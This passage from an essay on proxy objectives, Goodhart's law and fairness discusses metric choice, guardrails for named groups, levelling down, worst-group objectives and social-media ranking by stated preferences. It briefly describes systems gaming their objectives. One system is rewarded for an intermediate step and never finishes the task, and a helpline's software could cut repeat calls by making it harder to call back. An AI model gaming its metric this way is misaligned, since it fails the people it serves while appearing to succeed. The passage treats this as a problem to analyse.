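- Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state that minimises it is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

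Both conditions hold for the person who began with three units of each, but only Minimal Balance holds for the person who began with two. The results apply to the long run and do not show how soon the harm occurs.

### When the omitted attribute matters to one group

Neth notes that an attribute can represent one person's well-being, and the same idea extends easily to a group's. What follows is an inference from the model, as neither paper draws conclusions about demographic groups.

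Suppose a helpline divides its effort between speed, x, and patience with callers, y, and x² + y² can be at most 100. Younger callers are 90% of the total and benefit only from speed, while the other 10% are older and benefit only from patience. The average benefit is 0.9x + 0.1y, and the operator rewards speed.

| Stage | Younger callers' benefit | Older callers' benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
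| Start | 8 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Highest average | 9.94 | 1.10 | 9.06 |
| Speed fully optimised | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

Older callers lose everything while the average rises by 15%. The operator could measure every caller's true benefit, follow Neth's stopping rule perfectly and still take away most of the benefit older callers had. Actual Balance fails here because a helpline with no patience has a higher average than the original. A stopping rule protects a small group only if the operator applies it to that group's own results or uses a measure of value that gives extra weight to the worst-off.

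### Changing or combining labels

When the label causes the disadvantage, the direct remedy is to choose another label. Developers can train one model per candidate label on the same inputs, then compare whom each model selects and how those people fare on measures of the intended goal. The best evidence for this remedy still comes from the hospital algorithm, where changing the label removed most of the gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores.

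Making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate, although this is a common objection. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to the chosen label, so a change that lowers accuracy on a biased label may raise it on the quality that matters. This is right about biased labels, but when the label really is the goal, as when an insurer predicts spending to set aside reserves, a binding fairness constraint does reduce accuracy. Cofone also points to research on model multiplicity, the finding that many different models can be almost equally accurate, which often lets a developer choose a fairer one with little loss of accuracy.

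Developers can also combine several labels:

objective = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_K Y_K

A jobs site might give weight to clicks, applications and confirmed hires. Hsu and colleagues treat confirmed hires as the measure of success and the other two as proxies. This suggests choosing weights by how well they increase confirmed hires, which are rarer but more meaningful than clicks or applications.

Rewarding a step towards a goal can make a system stay at that step instead of reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple theoretical example, that this can happen even when the reward is small. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but each new success takes 50 steps, an average of two points a step. If the designers add five points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the system earns more by never finishing. A jobs site that rewards both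 clicks and hires runs a similar risk if clicks are so much easier to produce that they dominate the objective even at a low weight.

### Guardrail metrics for named groups

An operator that wants to keep its main objective can limit the harm that pursuing it does to particular groups:

maximise P(θ), subject to B_g(θ) ≥ B_g(θ₀) − δ_g for every named group g

P is the proxy objective, θ is the new version of the system and θ₀ is a baseline version. B_g measures the benefit to group g, and δ_g is the largest fall in that benefit the operator will accept. The result about holding omitted attributes constant supports this approach in theory, but a guardrail protects only the groups and benefits that someone has thought to measure.

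A guardrail that blocks only statistically significant falls in performance can be weaker than it looks. Suppose the helpline solves 70% of older callers' problems, and the operator approves any new version that causes no statistically significant fall. With 100 older callers on each version, the operator would miss a real fall of ten percentage points about two times in three. A safer rule is to require evidence that any fall is smaller than a set limit. With a limit of three points, the operator would need about 2,900 older callers per version to have an 80% chance of approving a version that is no worse.

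If each release may lower the older callers' rate by three points compared with the previous release, ten releases could lower it by 30 points. Comparing every release with the same dated baseline prevents this.

Meta's revenue guardrails restricted its action against scam adverts. This shows that such limits can constrain a company's decisions, but not that companies set equally firm limits to protect users.

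### Fairness constraints and worst-group objectives

A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups:

minimise L(θ), subject to |R_a(θ) − R_b(θ)| ≤ ε

L is the average loss, R_a and R_b are the two groups' losses, and ε is the largest gap permitted between them. Developers can try to keep the gap within ε by altering the training data, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, by building the constraint into training, or by adjusting the model's predictions afterwards. Amsterdam's pilot showed that a constraint met on old data may not hold for new applicants.

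A more basic problem is levelling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. In a hypothetical example, a model detects an illness in patients who have it.

| Version | Detected, younger patients | Detected, older patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model made worse for younger patients | 70% | 70% | 0 |
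| Model with a better test for older patients | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

A rule that allows no gap accepts only the version in the middle row, and that version helps nobody. Similarly, in four of six comparisons of Meta's system for balancing adverts, the gap between two groups narrowed but both saw the advert less often.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, describe a case in which a constraint harms the group it is meant to protect. One group has a higher rate of a deadly disease because its members lack access to good food. Requiring equal rates of diagnosis would mean diagnosing fewer of them, which would deny some of them preventive treatment. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the choice of constraint must account for how a prediction affects the person who receives it.

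The levelling-down objection is weaker when a system distributes a fixed number of places, such as job interviews, because a place that one group loses goes to someone else. Where a system can improve service for one group without taking it from another, a constraint on the gap between groups needs a second rule that prevents the operator from closing the gap by making anyone's results worse.

A worst-group objective avoids rewarding equality for its own sake:

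minimise the largest of R₁(θ), R₂(θ), …, R_K(θ)

The last version in the table above scores best on this objective, because 80% is the highest detection rate for the worst-served group. The evidence from people is limited but encouraging. Hashimoto's related remedy, which needs no group labels, raised satisfaction in the worse-served group of autocomplete users and lowered it only slightly in the other. The majority can lose much more than this. On the helpline with a single voice speed, 150 words per minute scores best on this objective but would nearly triple the average loss. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, so a group may look worst served only by chance.

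In preference training, a developer could fit a separate reward model r_k to each group's choices and train the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's average reward. This raises a problem that the helpline does not have, because people's choices between answers reveal only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score in one group's model would fit the data equally well, but it could change which group counts as worst off. In the earlier example about college aid, mentioning the Pell Grant costs each high-income student one unit and gives each low-income student 20. If both groups start at zero, a chatbot trained on the worst-group objective leaves the grant out, since mentioning it would put the high-income students at −1. If high-income students start at 30 and low-income students at 10, the chatbot mentions it. The developer has to decide how well off each group is to begin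 with, because collecting more comparisons would not reveal it.

### Different weights for different groups

A recommender could also stop using one set of weights for everybody:

score for a member of group g = w₁(g) × P(view) + w₂(g) × P(click) + w₃(g) × P(apply)

Hsu and colleagues prove that if the models' predictions are calibrated for all combinations of features, using a group's own ideal weights gives that group the greatest possible benefit. Users who browse and users who want jobs that fit their experience would each see the better job first.

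The legal objection is disparate treatment, since two people with the same history would see different jobs because of their age or sex. A good motive does not necessarily excuse it. The objection is strongest for jobs, housing and credit, where a wrong assumption about a group can deprive someone of an opportunity. It also depends on the attribute and the country. For example, it is weaker for age under British law.

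An operator can often avoid classifying people by letting them choose their own settings. A caller who wants a slower voice can ask for one without giving their age. But this helps only those who make a choice, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often struggle to use the controls on their feeds. The default therefore still matters, and the operator can choose it by maximising average benefit minus a penalty for the gap between groups, as Hsu and colleagues do.

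### Ranking by what users say they want

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. They could give more weight to stated preferences, or what users say they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They asked each user, for every tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it, then built a third feed from the ten tweets that user rated highest.

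In a preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that engagement was a fair guide to users' preferences overall. Users rejected 13% of tweets in both the engagement feed and the newest-first feed, and slightly preferred the engagement feed on average. But they rejected 22% of political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 16% in the newest-first feed. The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more tweets hostile to users' political opponents.

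The feed based on stated preferences contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The new objective would therefore have reduced users' overall exposure to anger and hostility, but perhaps worsened their isolation from opposing views. This comparison was exploratory, and each user's feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked.

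Milli and colleagues estimated effects separately by age, sex, race, education and income, but their main conclusions concern averages and political leaning. Their sample also skewed young, with 53% of participants aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. The study is therefore weak evidence about how changing the objective would affect older people.

Later studies have not filled that gap:

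- Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared (a mean correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted tended to express values they did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. The main text gives no results by age.
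- Kim and colleagues asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants judged their own feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement. The researchers had deliberately left out people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, and included no older adults.
- For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts in their own Twitter timelines, one ranked by a chosen value and the other by engagement, and tried to identify the value-ranked one. The task tests whether people can recognise the difference, not whether they are better off.

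Epstein and colleagues suggest that combining labels with a high weight on replies could serve one political group worse than another, even if no one's politics is an input. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. On average, the posts Democrats replied to conflicted with their values, whereas the posts Republicans replied to did not. The researchers did not vary the weights, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

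Platforms have some commercial reason to revise their objectives. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But survey answers are scarce. If older users seldom respond, the platform will have to guess their preferences from those of younger people, and the survey-based objective, though better, will also have label bias.

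### New metrics and old problems

Goodhart's law also applies to the objective that replaces a proxy. If the helpline stops rewarding short calls and instead counts repeat calls within a week as failures, the software can improve this figure by solving problems or by making it harder to call back. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are particularly prone to this problem because they simplify much richer ideas about equality. Using several metrics makes gaming harder, but Neth points out that even several metrics together can leave some things unmeasured.

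A practical defence is to keep one measure of the goal, such as follow-up calls to a random sample of users, out of optimisation. These calls cost money, and Neth's way to think about the expense is to compare it with the ideal proxy loss, the difference between the best achievable value and the value that maximising the proxy would produce. In the example of happiness and beauty, this loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 units, so pursuing true value directly would be worthwhile if it sacrificed less than that.

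Frequent changes to the objective also make it difficult to tell whether a service is improving, and let managers choose a flattering metric. If the service has not changed, and each of five unrelated metrics has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. A manager who picks the metric afterwards can report that one.

Never revising an objective also has drawbacks. Neth argues that "moving the goalpost" is often reasonable when it means correcting an imperfect proxy. An operator can address both concerns by reviewing the objective often but changing it only for reasons set in advance, such as a guardrail breach or evidence that the label no longer tracks the goal. Slow revision can be harmful too. The revised UK liver score took almost three years to go live and kept the five-year limit.

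### Safeguards for a change of metric

For every version of a metric, the operator should record the date, the exact definition, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it. The operator should also record which groups it expects to gain or lose, so that others can check the prediction later.

Reporting the old and new metrics side by side for several months lets readers compare performance before and after the change. If a helpline reports that it contained 80% of calls in June, then switches metrics and reports that it solved 58% of problems in July, readers cannot tell whether the service got worse. The overlap can also reveal differences that the old metric missed, such as when two age groups have the same containment rate but the agent helps far fewer of the older callers. Where the old logs contain enough information, the operator can also calculate the new metric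 for past years.

*Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends using several metrics instead of one, commissioning external audits, combining numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects most. For the helpline, this could mean publishing call length alongside the share of problems solved, having an outside auditor recalculate both by age, and listening to recordings of failed calls.

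The framework takes time and money, and its parts can conflict. *Building less-flawed metrics* notes that many desirable properties of metrics are in tension. For example, ten measures may give a fuller picture than one, but they are harder to understand and offer more chances to pick a favourable result. Naming in advance the measures that can trigger a change reduces that risk.

Consultation is most useful before the operator has settled on a metric. An operator that only asks users to choose between finished metrics would miss objections like those of the patient charity that questioned the liver score's five-year limit, or the Amsterdam welfare recipients who opposed the whole project. One way to start earlier, suggested by Kim and colleagues' exercise, is to ask people to design a service for someone else and explain their trade-offs. For a helpline, the participants should include people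 who have given up on calling. The operator would have to find them through charities, families or letters instead of its call records.
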